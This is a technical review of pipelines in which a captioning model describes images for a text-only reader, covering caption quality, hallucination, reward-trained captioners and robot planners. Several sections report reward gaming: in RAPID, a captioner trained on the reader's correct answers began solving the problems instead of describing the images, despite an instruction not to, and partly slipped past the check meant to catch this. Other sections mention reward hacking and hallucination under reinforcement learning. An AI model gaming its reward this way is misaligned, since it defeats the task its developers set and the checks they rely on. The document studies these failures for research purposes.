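Omission is the larger problem for the weaker captioners, but for GPT-5 the two kinds of failure are almost equally common. The reader also causes some wrong answers, because it can misread a correct caption and has to answer yes-or-no questions even if the caption does not mention the subject.

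Caption length has a strong effect on accuracy, up to a point. When GPT-5 wrote a very short caption of each photograph, the reader answered 41.6% of the questions correctly. With a detailed description it answered 86.7%, and with a very long one 88.9%. Only a sentence of instruction changed while both modules stayed the same, yet the effect was larger than the difference between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. How much a reader appears to depend on its captions can therefore vary with how the developer asks for the description.

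Yang and colleagues gave the captioners the taxonomy as a checklist and asked for a description under each heading that applied. The captions were even longer than those from the plain request for a very long caption, but results were worse in 23 of the 25 categories and fell by an average of 10.8 points across all 25. In their example, GPT-5 filled in the headings like a form and gave much less information.

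Captions of any length omit some facts. No captioner's text let the reader answer correctly whether a canopy above a scooter was open or closed. With captions from 90% of the captioners, the reader also failed a question about where some boxes were relative to papers on a shelf. People seldom mention such details, but a robot that has to pick up the papers needs them.

*Read Before You Use* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that store what they have seen. It took 245 stored memories that held enough information to answer a question and replaced their images with captions. The memories still held enough information in 60.8% of cases with captions by GPT-4o-mini and in 67.3% with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. Most of GPT-4o-mini's failures were partial because the caption kept the general scene but lost a particular detail. One screenshot contained a small loading spinner, which a caption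 left out or described as a gear icon. Neither captioner identified the seeds that a player was holding in another scene.

Captioners can improve on this without any change to the reader. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with rewards for captions that met a list of criteria for each image. It tested captions using the procedure from *Prism*, with a fixed text-only reader and five question-answering tests.

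| Captioner | CaptionQA | DocVQA (documents) | TextVQA (text in photographs) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.9 | 75.1 | 56.7 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after caption training | 84.2 | 79.1 | 58.3 | 67.2 |

Training the small captioner to describe more carefully helped more than replacing it with a model four times as large. The gain was nearly 10 points on documents and almost nothing on text in photographs. The reader was the same in every row, so its prior contributes to each score but cannot easily explain the differences between them.

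People or programs that judge captions directly can prefer a caption that leaves out details the reader needs, such as the word on a sign. In comparisons on other image collections, a language model preferred the trained captioner's text to the original captioner's 72.8% of the time, while average question-answering accuracy rose by 4 points. Captions from a competing method won 69.9% of such comparisons, yet on TextVQA the reader scored lower with them than with the original captions.

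### Captions that follow the question

Because a captioner cannot mention everything, Plug-and-Play VQA (Tiong and colleagues) focuses its captions on what the question is about. It does this through the matching model, so the captioner never receives the question. When the matching model scores how well the image and the question fit together, it assigns an attention value to each pair of question word and image patch. The system multiplies each value by its gradient, which measures how much the score would change with it, drops negative results, and sums the rest over the question's words to get each patch's relevance. For every caption, it then draws 20 patches at random, favouring the relevant ones.

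This table compares several ways of writing the captions for the same reader:

| Captions | Number | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 0 | 33.4 | 10.3 |
| Generic | 5 | 53.5 | 26.6 |
| Question-guided | 5 | 56.3 | 27.0 |
| Written by people, without the question | 5 | 56.9 | 28.1 |
| Generic | 100 | 58.6 | 31.9 |
| Question-guided | 100 | 62.1 | 34.1 |

With five captions, guidance adds 2.8 points on VQAv2 and brings the system close to its performance with human captions. With 100 captions, guidance adds 3.5 points. Increasing the number of generic captions adds 5.1 points, so quantity helps more than guidance, and the two work together. Extra captions stop helping once the reader's input is full, which happened at about 40 when the system joined them all into one passage. To use all 100, the system had to encode each caption separately with the question and then combine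 the results.

A guided caption can supply a fact that the reader would otherwise have to guess. When asked the colour of a bird's eyes, the reader answered "green" from generic captions that did not mention the eyes, and correctly answered "yellow" from a guided caption that did.

The query-specific instructions in *Prism* give the captioner a fuller hint in the form of a written request. With them, GPT-4o gained 6.1 points overall and 10 points on questions about fine detail. But with Gemini Pro as the captioner, the score on science and technology questions fell from 23.2% to 19.2%. Qiao and colleagues suggest that captioners sometimes misunderstand requests from specialised fields.

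Guidance makes the caption more relevant but less complete. In Plug-and-Play VQA, the matching model selects which parts of the image the captioner describes, and the captions do not show why those parts were selected. If the matching model misses the right patch, a reader will see only a fluent description of another part of the image. A useful log would therefore include both the captions and the relevance the matching model assigned to each patch.

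### When the captioner guesses

Captions can reflect the captioner's prior as well as the image, although the discussion so far has treated them as incomplete but accurate records. A captioner may call a banana yellow because bananas usually are, or name objects that are not there. For example, a captioner trained on pictures of desks may mention a keyboard in front of a monitor when the keyboard is hidden or absent.

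*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR to measure such errors. CHAIR compares the objects a caption names with those that people have marked or mentioned for the same picture. One version gives the share of named objects that are absent, and the other gives the share of captions that name at least one absent object. If ten captions name 40 objects, and two of those captions name three absent objects between them, the scores are 3/40, or 7.5%, and 2/10, or 20%. CHAIR works from a fixed list of everyday objects, so it misses errors such as a wrong colour or an invented action.

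The hallucination questions in CaptionQA cover more kinds of error. They concern objects that would be likely in the scene but are absent, a husky that could pass for a wolf, white sand that resembles snow, and a person who appears to be running but is standing still. A captioner that relied on the usual pattern would get each of these wrong. Captioners averaged 85.3% on these questions, the highest average of the six categories for photographs, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the models largely avoid false claims.

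The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, and a caption that never mentions a cat lets the reader answer correctly that there is no cat. When captions went from very short to detailed, the score in this category rose only 15 points, compared with an average of about 34, as one would expect if captions that say little already scored well. The exact figure is also doubtful. The summary gives every photograph category a lowest score above 42%, but two captioners scored below 39% on the photographs as a whole, which is impossible if the summary includes them. The score is also based on the reader's answers, so unlike CHAIR, it does not measure the share of captions with invented content.

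Guesses by captioners also make it harder to interpret experiments that exchange them. On typical pictures, a captioner that mentions a keyboard whenever it detects a monitor will usually be right, and its captions will help the reader. Its score doesn't show whether it detected the keyboard or assumed it. An experimenter could find out by using pictures of desks with a monitor but no keyboard, just as unusual pictures can expose the prior of an end-to-end model.

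In a worked example in *Be My Eyes*, the captioner's guess about a plant's habitat decides the answer. The task is to identify the group of plants shown in a botanical drawing, and the choice comes down to grasses or sedges, which look alike. The captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describes long, narrow leaves and infers from the structure of the leaves and flowers that the plant is probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. GPT-4 finds that the description fits both groups and correctly chooses sedges because they often grow in wet places. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose grasses when it answered alone from the same drawing.

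## What changes when the modules are trained through the text

A frozen captioner cannot learn which details help the model that reads its captions. Developers can instead train the captioner by rewarding captions that lead that model to correct answers. The captions stay in ordinary language during this training, but a caption can now be rewarded even if it describes the image poorly. Comparing trained captioners with frozen ones shows how much freezing reduces accuracy and how much it helps keep captions faithful to the image.

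### A captioner rewarded for correct answers

In *Perceptual Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning via Reward-Optimized Captioning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the captioner and left the reader frozen. They first called their method RACRO and renamed it RAPID in a 2026 revision. The captioner is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 or 32 billion parameters. The reader that scores its captions is a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The training set has 38,870 questions about images, each with an answer a program can check.

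Each round of training has five steps:

1. The captioner receives an image and a question, with an instruction to describe the image and not to answer. It writes several captions (four in the 2025 version).
2. The reader receives the question with one caption at a time and works out an answer without the image.
3. A program awards 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. A prompted model checks whether the captioner's output contains a description at all. If it doesn't, the program subtracts 0.1.
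5. The program compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the captioner's weights to make the better outputs more likely. The reader's weights stay the same.

The comparison in the last step uses a score called the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an output more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Here is an invented group of four outputs for one geometry question:

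| Captioner's output | Reader's answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description with the needed length | Correct | 1.0 | +1.10 |
| Description without the needed length | Wrong | 0.0 | −1.00 |
| Worked solution with no description | Correct | 0.9 | +0.89 |
| Description with a misread length | Wrong | 0.0 | −1.00 |

The worked solution's advantage is slightly lower than the good description's, but it is still strongly positive because the other two outputs failed. The penalty has a much larger effect on easy questions. If all four outputs led to the correct answer, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Dividing by their very small standard deviation would magnify the difference and give the worked solution an advantage of −1.73. The penalty therefore discourages solving mainly where a description would have worked just as well.

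### When the captioner solves the problem

Gou and colleagues added the penalty because, without it, the captioner began to solve the problems instead of describing the images, and the share of its outputs that contained a caption fell quickly. With the penalty, the share stayed above 95% for the first 150 training steps. The captioner's prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to answer, but the reward favoured answers because a reader that receives a correct solution only has to copy it.

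The check for a description lets some solutions through. Gou and colleagues reviewed 400 outputs of a trained captioner by hand and found 19 that were solutions or otherwise invalid. The check had caught 14 and missed 5. In their example of a miss, the output starts with a line introducing a description of the image, then derives the circumference of a circle and ends with the result, 25.12 cm. They call the check highly accurate, which is fair for valid captions, since it wrongly rejected only 2 of 381. But it missed about a quarter of the invalid outputs, though that rate is rough because there were only 19.

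The audit also counts an output as a valid caption if it contains both a description and a solution, so it does not show how often the captioner included the answer. One published caption lists the connections in two diagrams and then concludes that the diagrams do not have the same structure, which answers the question. Gou and colleagues deliberately accept such mixtures. They argue that if someone asks what time a clock shows, a good caption will naturally mention that the hands point to 3:15.

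### How much the captions contribute

The training improved accuracy. Averaged over seven image-based tests of mathematics, science and logic, the 7-billion-parameter vision model scored 42.0% by itself. An untrained pipeline, in which it wrote captions for an 8-billion-parameter text-only model, scored 47.5%, and the full method, with training, scored 53.2%.

The last figure overstates what better captions achieved, because the full method also trains the vision model to solve problems by itself and, when the system is in use, gives the reader that model's tentative solution along with the caption. The reader is prompted to output this solution unless it has enough evidence that the solution is wrong.

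The two kinds of training were tested separately and together on the smaller captioner, which has 3 billion parameters. The untrained split scored 42.8%. Training the vision model to solve problems raised this to 46.1%, and training its captions as well raised it to 47.9%. Caption training alone gave 47.3%. Caption training therefore adds 4.5 points on its own but only 1.8 after problem-solving training, so the gains from the two evidently overlap.

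The 2025 version of the study includes a blind run and also separates the caption from the tentative solution. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter captioner with the reader that had scored its captions:

| What the reader receives besides the question | Average of seven tests | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | 22.1 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Untrained caption | 33.6 | 35.8 | 27.9 |
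| Tentative solution | 43.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| Tentative solution and untrained caption | 45.3 | 37.6 | 42.3 |
| Tentative solution and trained caption | 46.9 | 38.9 | 45.3 |

Captions alone raise the average by 11.5 points over the blind run, while tentative solutions alone raise it by 21.1. Adding an untrained caption to the solution raises the average by another 2.1 points, and training the captions adds 1.6 more. On MathVision, which contains competition mathematics, the reader scores the same with only a caption as in the blind run. On MathVerse, whose questions in this version appear inside the image, captions nearly triple its score. The comparison has no run with trained captions alone, so it doesn't show how far training can improve a pipeline that passes on only descriptions.

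When Gou and colleagues included the tentative solution while scoring captions, the trained system's average fell from 46.9% to 45.8%. They explain that the reader could rely on the solution and ignore the caption, so the reward no longer measured whether the caption was good.

### Better descriptions and shorter ones

Training improved the descriptions even if any answers in them are disregarded. When asked what percentage of a school's pupils were in Grade 2, the untrained 3-billion-parameter captioner repeated the question. After training, it listed the number of pupils in each of the five grades, from which a reader can calculate that about 24% were in Grade 2. Four people compared captions for 100 questions and on balance preferred the trained captioner's text for 62% of them and the untrained captioner's for 6%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o, instructed to disregard any solution in a caption,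 agreed with them 87% of the time.

The captioner learned to include more or less detail depending on which reader scored its captions. Captions averaged 654 tokens when the imitation of DeepSeek-R1 scored them and 153 when Qwen3-8B, a stronger reader, did. Gou and colleagues suggest that the stronger reader could reach the correct answer from a shorter caption and so rewarded leaving details out.

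If that is right, the reward trains the captioner to rely on its reader's prior. A caption that omits a right angle gets the full reward if the reader correctly assumes one. A weaker reader would have failed, and the captioner would have learned to mention the angle. Captions trained with a strong reader may therefore be accurate and still leave out part of the basis for the answer.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. The reported average fell from 53.2% to 51.1% with the stronger scoring reader, but the same average and seven test scores also appear for two other experiments, one that rewarded longer captions and one that penalised captions containing any part of a solution. Three different training runs are unlikely to match on all seven tests, so at least two sets of figures are probably copying errors. Gou and colleagues also describe the run with longer captions as slightly better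 than the run without, which is inconsistent with identical scores. Their claim that a strict ban on solutions harms accuracy relies on one of these sets.

Freezing the reader barely lowered the average score in this system. When Gou and colleagues trained the reader, Qwen3-8B, on the finished captions, the average rose only from 53.2% to 53.3%. Freezing also let them pair the trained captioner with readers it had not been trained with. The 7-billion-parameter captioner scored 51.0% with a 4-billion-parameter reader, 53.2% with Qwen3-8B and 53.6% with a 14-billion-parameter reader. Two end-to-end models built on Qwen3-8B scored higher, at 58.6% and 60.3%, but Gou and colleagues estimate that training those models took roughly a thousand times as much computation.

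### Whether an answer in plain words is a side channel

Anyone can see from the caption what the captioner passed on and how the reader could have used it, so an answer such as "25.12 cm" in a caption is not a learned side channel. In one respect, the final answer is easier to trace in the log than it was before training, because the reader probably copied it from the caption.

The log no longer contains a description of what was in the image. A person can check "the radius is 4 cm" against the picture, but not "the circumference is 25.12 cm", which combines a reading of the picture with a formula and a calculation. The captioner does all three steps and the text records only the result, so if the result is wrong, the error could be in any of them. A caption that gives the answer may still be an observation, as with the clock, where the two are the same statement. A more useful test is whether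 someone could confirm each statement by looking at the image.

*Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule that Gou and colleagues rejected. Its system, PRCO, trains one vision-language model as both captioner and reader. A separate language model checks each caption for the answer. A caption that contains the answer receives no reward, and any other caption receives a reward equal to the fraction of the reader's eight attempts that are correct. PRCO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests from 42.5% to 49.6%, while ordinary training on final answers raised it to 45.5%. On one of the tests, perception errors fell by 39.2% with PRCO and by 7.6% with ordinary training. Good results are therefore possible under the strict rule, although a checker that looks only for the answer can still pass a caption that contains most of the calculation.

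PRCO is a text-only pipeline for the first 40 of its 200 training steps, when the reader has only the caption. After that, the reader also receives the image. Miao and colleagues introduced the delay because a reader that had the image too early tended to ignore the caption and solve the problem directly. So when the reader has both, a caption can describe the image well and still have little effect on the answer.

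Even with a check for leaked answers, the reward cannot distinguish a captioner's lucky guess from an observation. *CapRL* (2025) reduces the influence of the reader's guesses by scoring captions only on multiple-choice questions that need the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) checks the captions themselves by having a vision-language model find where a caption differs from a reference description and compare each difference with the image. The paper warns that this does not eliminate *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. According to *CCCaption* (2026), reinforcement learning has also led to overly long captions and severe hallucinations.

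In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the description and the answer remain disconnected after training. Their model writes a description, reasons and answers, all with access to the image. It earns an extra reward if it can also answer from its description alone. After training, they gave the descriptions to Gemini 2.5 Flash without the images and counted the cases where Gemini failed but the model had been right. On seven tests, these cases made up 4% to 13% of all questions.

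The extra reward made little difference to that rate. Li and colleagues report that the average fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures do not match their results for the individual tests, which average 9.1% before and 8.4% after for the smaller model and 8.7% both times for the larger. The method may also miss some cases, since Gemini can sometimes guess the answer from a poor description.

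### Leakage and drift in earlier systems

Researchers met the same difficulties in much simpler systems. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named features of an image, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those features alone. Like a caption, the features are supposed to explain the final prediction. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the feature scores also carried information that their names didn't describe. They called this leakage. For example, a score of 0.7 instead of 0.6 for "red wing" might reflect the background of the photograph, and the species predictor can learn to use the difference.

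Leakage occurred even when the feature predictor was fully trained before the species predictor's training began. The species predictor learned to exploit accidental patterns in the feature predictor's output, though the feature predictor had never learned to help it. Freezing the captioner is therefore not enough to prevent leakage if the reader still trains on its captions, as VISTA's reader does. Words leave less room for such patterns than finely graded scores do, but a long caption can still contain them in its many choices of wording.

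When sender and receiver train together, the meaning of words can change too. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela joined a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one and rewarded the pair for good German. The German improved, but the intermediate English moved away from normal usage. Rewarding fluent English kept the grammar intact, but also requiring the English to match a picture preserved its meaning best. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), Jacob, Lewis and Andreas studied a strategy game in which one agent writes instructions and another carries them out. Joint training again shifted the meaning of the messages, but training on several tasks at once reduced the shift.

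RAPID trains only its captioner, so it lies between these systems and a fully frozen pipeline. The captioner cannot change what "red" means to a reader whose weights are fixed, but it can learn wordings that happen to work well with that reader. New readers could use the captions without training, which suggests that RAPID did not depend much on such wordings. This result does not rule out answers leaking into the captions, because any reader could copy them.

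### Vectors instead of text

In *Latent-Lens*, Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026) replaced the text with a small trained connector between two frozen models, a vision-language model with 256 million parameters and a text-only reader with 500 million. The system is therefore not a text-only pipeline.

The vision model processes the image and the question through its 30 layers. At each layer, the connector takes the list of numbers at the last position of the input, the point from which the model would begin its reply. It averages these lists over the first ten layers, the middle ten and the last ten, and a small network converts the three averages into vectors of the size the reader uses for words. The vectors go in ahead of the question. Small trained additions to the reader's attention layers teach it to use them. Together, the connector and these additions have 1.6 million parameters,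 and Shahdloo and colleagues trained them on 4,000 examples for CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For GQA, which has questions about photographs, they used 9,600 examples. The results are in per cent:

| System | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model alone | 58.6 | 41.8 |
| Frozen reader, blind | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| Frozen reader with the vision model's text | 11.2 | 35.2 |
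| Trained reader, blind | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| Trained reader with the vision model's text | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Trained reader with text from a better prompt | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| Trained reader with vectors | 81.0 | 65.4 |

The frozen text pipeline's 11.2% on CLEVR is weak evidence against captions because its messages were hardly captions. The prompt called for a single word or short phrase, and the vision model's messages on CLEVR averaged one word. When asked to count certain objects, it might pass on only "7." A language model that copied every message should have scored about 58.6%, like the vision model itself. The frozen language model evidently failed to use correct answers already in its prompt, so the low score reflects the weakness of this very small model more than the limits of text.

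Training the reader raised its blind score on CLEVR from 1.5% to 42.4%. That gain cannot come from the images, so the reader must have learned the expected form of the answers and which ones are common. With the one-word messages, the trained reader scored almost the same as the vision model alone, as it would if it had learned to copy them. A better prompt, for one or two sentences of relevant visual evidence, raised the score to 69.5%.

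The vectors added 38.6 points to the trained reader's blind score on CLEVR, and the better text added 27.1, or about 70% as much. The 11.5-point difference is a fairer estimate of the loss from using text here than the 69.8-point gap between the vectors and the frozen text pipeline. It is still a rough estimate, because the vector score averages three runs with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and the vector system had 1.6 million trained parameters, compared with 0.3 million for the readers that received text. On GQA, the vectors led the one-word messages by only 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

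People can't read the messages that achieve this accuracy, and Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are harder to inspect and audit than text. With the one-word messages, anyone can see that the vision model passed on an answer instead of a description. The vectors may also pass on an answer, since they come from the point where the vision model is about to reply. A simple classifier could predict the correct answer to 70.1% of CLEVR questions from the average of the last ten layers. Someone reading the log can't tell whether the vectors contain a description of the scene, a nearly finished answer or both.

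Passing vectors also makes it harder to replace either model. Shahdloo and colleagues had to train a new connector for each pair they tested, while RAPID's captioner worked with new readers without retraining. But vectors are faster. Producing an answer took 0.78 seconds with vectors and 2.14 seconds when the vision model first wrote a 50-token description.

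## Robots and planners that see through text

When a text-only pipeline controls a robot, a planner that relies on its prior instead of the caption can send the robot to fetch something that is not there. But acting also produces evidence, since the next caption can describe whether the step succeeded or failed.

### The Socratic robot

Zeng and colleagues built one of the first such systems in 2022, for a simulated arm above a table of coloured blocks and bowls. An object detector called ViLD finds the objects, and their names go into a list, such as cyan block, yellow block, brown block and green bowl. GPT-3 receives the list with a person's instruction, such as to move all the blocks to the top left corner. It continues the text with one line of code per step, each naming an object to pick up and a place to put it. A pretrained control policy then carries out each line.

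The list has no positions, so GPT-3 has no information about which block is nearest or whether one is on top of another. The control policy can allow for this because it receives the camera image along with each line of code. Visual information therefore reaches the arm through both readable text and the image itself. If the arm picks up the wrong block after a correct instruction, a reader cannot tell why from the text.

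If the plan names an object that is missing from the list, the name must have come from the instruction or from GPT-3's prior. The prior is little help on this table, because a language model can't infer from general knowledge that there is a cyan block next to a green bowl, though it could guess many of the objects in a kitchen correctly. Zeng and colleagues present the robot as a demonstration and did not score it as they scored their captions.

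### An event log of someone's day

They also turned first-person video into a text log that could be used to answer questions later. For each selected frame, CLIP picks the best-matching names of places and objects. GPT-3 generates activities that fit those names, CLIP ranks the activities by how well they match the frame, and GPT-3 writes a one-sentence summary. The summaries and their times form the log. GPT-3 then answers questions about the day as if the log were a short story.

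In this design, the language model's prior affects the caption before anyone asks a question. In one example, CLIP's lists included a campsite, a fire, marshmallows and a camp chair, but no people. GPT-3's summary had the wearer enjoying the company of friends around the fire, which was corrected to family. The answers can add another assumption. When asked when the wearer last drank coffee, GPT-3 answered 10:17, the time at which the log has them making it.

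The prior can also remove details. For a scene with wine and a woman, CLIP's suggested places were a nursing home, a landfill and a living room, and GPT-3's summary left out the first two. This was probably an improvement, but Zeng and colleagues warn that the same process may drop a rare event that really happened, such as a purple unicorn at Halloween.

Forecasts depend most on the prior, because GPT-3 makes them by continuing the log. In the published example, the log records a sandwich in the kitchen and work on a laptop, and GPT-3 predicts buying groceries, driving a car, visiting a park and seeing a television at home. Zeng and colleagues note that, without further context, such forecasts are likely to lean towards typical schedules in GPT-3's training text. That is reasonable for a forecast, but an entry such as "I am driving a car" has the same form whether it was observed or predicted,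 so a robot that used the log as its memory would need a label on every forecast.

### SayCan's two factors

SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), keeps the prior separate from the evidence. Its robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". A language model estimates how likely each description is to come next, given the instruction and the steps so far. A second model estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

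score = p(skill | instruction, earlier steps) × p(success | image, skill)

The language model receives no description of the scene, so the first factor is its prior over the next step. Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink when no sponge is within reach. The numbers are invented, and other skills share the remaining probability:

| Skill | Language model's preference | Chance of success | Product |
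|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

By itself, the language model would select picking up a sponge that is not there, because it scores that skill above finding a sponge by 5 to 3. But finding a sponge is nine times as likely to succeed, so multiplying the model's scores by the chances of success favours finding one by 5.4 to 1. Once the robot reaches a sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.90. If the language model's scores stayed the same, picking up the sponge would then win with a combined score of 0.45.

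The two columns show how much the prior contributed to each choice, but not why the language model scored one skill above another. The rule also limits the image's influence, because a chance of success cannot exceed 1. If the language model gives one skill a thousandth of the probability it gives another, the first can be chosen only if the second is almost certain to fail. The image affects only the estimated chance of success. Broken glass in the spill would change neither factor, because the sponge would be just as easy to pick up.

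Later in 2022, Huang, Xia and colleagues added reports about the scene to the planner's prompt in *Inner Monologue*. The reports covered whether the last step had succeeded, which objects were present, and answers to questions the planner asked. On a real table, the robot completed far more tasks with both success reports and object lists than with either alone. In a kitchen, the reports helped especially when people deliberately disrupted the robot's work. The planner evidently used the reports, but in some cases it ignored them and proposed steps with objects that were not in the scene.

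Chakraborty and colleagues removed objects from scene lists and found that much stronger language models still planned steps involving the missing objects in 2025. SayCan's second factor could stop some of these steps, because an attempt to pick up a missing object should have a low chance of success. A planner that has only a prompt has no such safeguard unless its developers add one.

### Questions about real buildings

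*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of blind and captioned readers in a setting relevant to robots. It has more than 1,600 questions about over 180 real homes and offices, such as where someone left a paper bag. People wrote the questions after watching a video tour of each place. In the main version of the task, the system receives frames from the same tour. In a second version, it has to explore a simulated copy of the building before answering.

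Systems give free-form answers. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human one and marks it from 1 to 5, where 1 earns no credit and 5 earns full credit. Because answers can earn partial credit, the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Majumdar and colleagues found that GPT-4's marks agreed with those of human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another.

They tested two readers, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, with different kinds of text. The captions came from LLaVA-1.5, which described 50 frames of each tour. A *scene graph* instead lists the objects found in the video with descriptions and positions in three dimensions. These are the scores in the main setting:

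| What the reader receives besides the question | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | 33.5 | 28.3 |
| Frame captions | 43.6 | 36.8 |
| Scene graph from ConceptGraphs | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| Scene graph from Sparse Voxel Map | 38.9 | 34.3 |

GPT-4V, an end-to-end model, scored 55.3 from 50 frames, and people scored 86.8. Captions raised GPT-4's score 10.1 points above its blind score, and GPT-4V scored 21.8 points above that same blind score. When asked the colour of a staircase railing, the blind GPT-4 answered "brown", which is often right because many houses have brown railings.

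The scores with captions also include some blind answers. Language models given captions often declined to answer, and Majumdar and colleagues could not get them to guess by changing the prompt. Whenever a model declined, the researchers instead scored the answer it gave without captions. GPT-4 with captions or scene graphs declined up to 55% of the time, compared with at most 12% for GPT-4V and the LLaMA-2 systems.

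This substitution could account for much of a score. Suppose GPT-4 declined to answer 55% of the questions from frame captions, and its blind answers to those questions, which came from the prior alone, scored the usual 33.5. Those blind answers would contribute 18.4 of its 43.6 points, and its answers from captions would have averaged about 56. Captions that contained enough to answer would then have been much better than the total suggests. A robot's log should record when an answer comes from the prior, because it otherwise looks the same as one from the caption.

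Although the scene graphs included positions, readers did no better with them than with frame captions, even on spatial questions. Removing the coordinates and sizes made little difference, so the readers evidently could not make good use of coordinates in text. In the exploration setting, GPT-4 scored 35.5 blind, 38.1 with captions and about 34 with either kind of scene graph. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so neither captions nor scene graphs clearly improved on the blind score. Majumdar and colleagues attribute part of the problem to long exploration routes, which filled the text with irrelevant detail.

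### Later results for household questions

Newer systems have made moderate progress on the same questions. *GraphPad* (2025) reports 52.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash with video frames and 55.3 when the model can also update a scene graph while answering. The best automated system in its comparison, 3D-Mem with GPT-4V, scored 57.2. *GraphEQA* (2024) reports 53.6 in the exploration setting, where GPT-4V had scored 41.8 on a sample of 184 questions. The paper attributes its lead to more purposeful exploration and a smaller, more relevant memory, so reading descriptions does not account for all of the gain.

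On other tests, models from 2026 remain well behind people. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 57.67 on six sets of questions about recorded scenes, compared with 85.89 for people. GPT-5.5 also completed 83.18% of the paper's 220 interactive tasks. Several smaller models answered questions about these tasks moderately well but completed almost none of them, so a good score on questions is weak evidence that a model can act on what it is shown.

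A robot also needs to know when not to answer. *When Robots Should Say “I Don’t Know”* (2025) rewrites each OpenEQA question so that the right response is to abstain. The best model abstained on 42.79% of the rewritten questions, and people on 91.17%. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem, because the trained models relied too much on cues in the wording. GPT-4's frequent refusals in the 2024 tests are consistent with this, because those questions had answers. A model can decline too often when its captions are poor and still fail to notice a question that nobody could answer.

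A robot can also give the right answer without having seen the evidence for it. For example, ordinary scoring gives full credit to a robot that correctly answers "brown" about a railing it never reached. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) introduces a measure that can give such answers less credit, because it accounts for both how well an answer is grounded and how reliable the exploration was. It uses 2,044 questions paired with exploration routes.

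### Questions calculated from measured positions

The campus study by Sankar and Xu, a preprint from September 2026, uses questions whose answers are much harder to guess. A program generated them from the annotated positions of objects up to 40 metres away in a campus robot's camera view. The five kinds of question ask how many objects of a given type are visible, which side the nearest one is on, how far away it is, which type of object is nearest, and which is closest to the robot's forward path.

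Sankar and Xu used 1,366 questions to develop their system and fixed their criterion for success before generating another 1,328 for the final test. The system had to beat an image model with a language model of the same size, at both 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead had to lie entirely above zero. The final questions came from new moments in the same 21 recordings, so the test does not show how the system would do in another place.

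The captioner combines several frozen modules. Two detectors find most of the objects, and a third can add types they missed. The system estimates each distance from the ground position, the two front cameras, the typical height of that type of object and a depth model, then takes the median of the four estimates. The typical height is a kind of prior, but here an engineer can inspect it. A fixed program then turns the results into short statements, such as that the nearest bollard is "5 to 15 meters away, on the left side". The program is allowed to use the type of question, but not the options or the answer.

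At 7 billion parameters, the system's lead of 4.3 points (78.9% to 74.6%) had a confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.9. At 3 billion, it scored 76.7% and the image model 69.1%. The larger reader's blind score, 40.9% overall against 33.3% by chance, varied greatly by type of question, and so did the system's lead:

| Question type | Blind accuracy (%) | Lead over the image model (points) |
|---|---|---|
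| Counting | 27.8 | +13.6 |
| Side of the nearest object | 43.9 | −2.4 |
| Nearest type of object | 31.3 | −6.2 |
| Distance | 43.7 | +18.9 |
| Object closest to the path | 60.4 | −4.2 |

The confidence intervals for −2.4 and −4.2 include zero, so those differences may be due to chance. The blind score of 60.4% for objects near the path is high. Some kinds of object probably stand beside paths more often than others, and the reader's prior may reflect this. The prior therefore helped considerably with one type of question, even in a test built from measurements.

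The comparison favours the text system in some ways. Its detectors had been trained on campus recordings, unlike the image model, and the text system used two cameras while the image model received one picture. When Sankar and Xu fine-tuned both kinds of 3-billion-parameter model on the same 16,000 questions, the image model scored 84.4% and the text reader 84.0%, a difference too small to show which is better.

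### Whether the reader only matches words

Sankar and Xu tested whether the reader led the image model only because it matched the program's distance ranges to identically worded options. They reworded every question and option without changing the correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter reader scored 79.1%, almost the same as before, and its lead grew to 7.4 points. With 3 billion parameters, the lead fell from 7.6 points to 4.1 but remained statistically clear.

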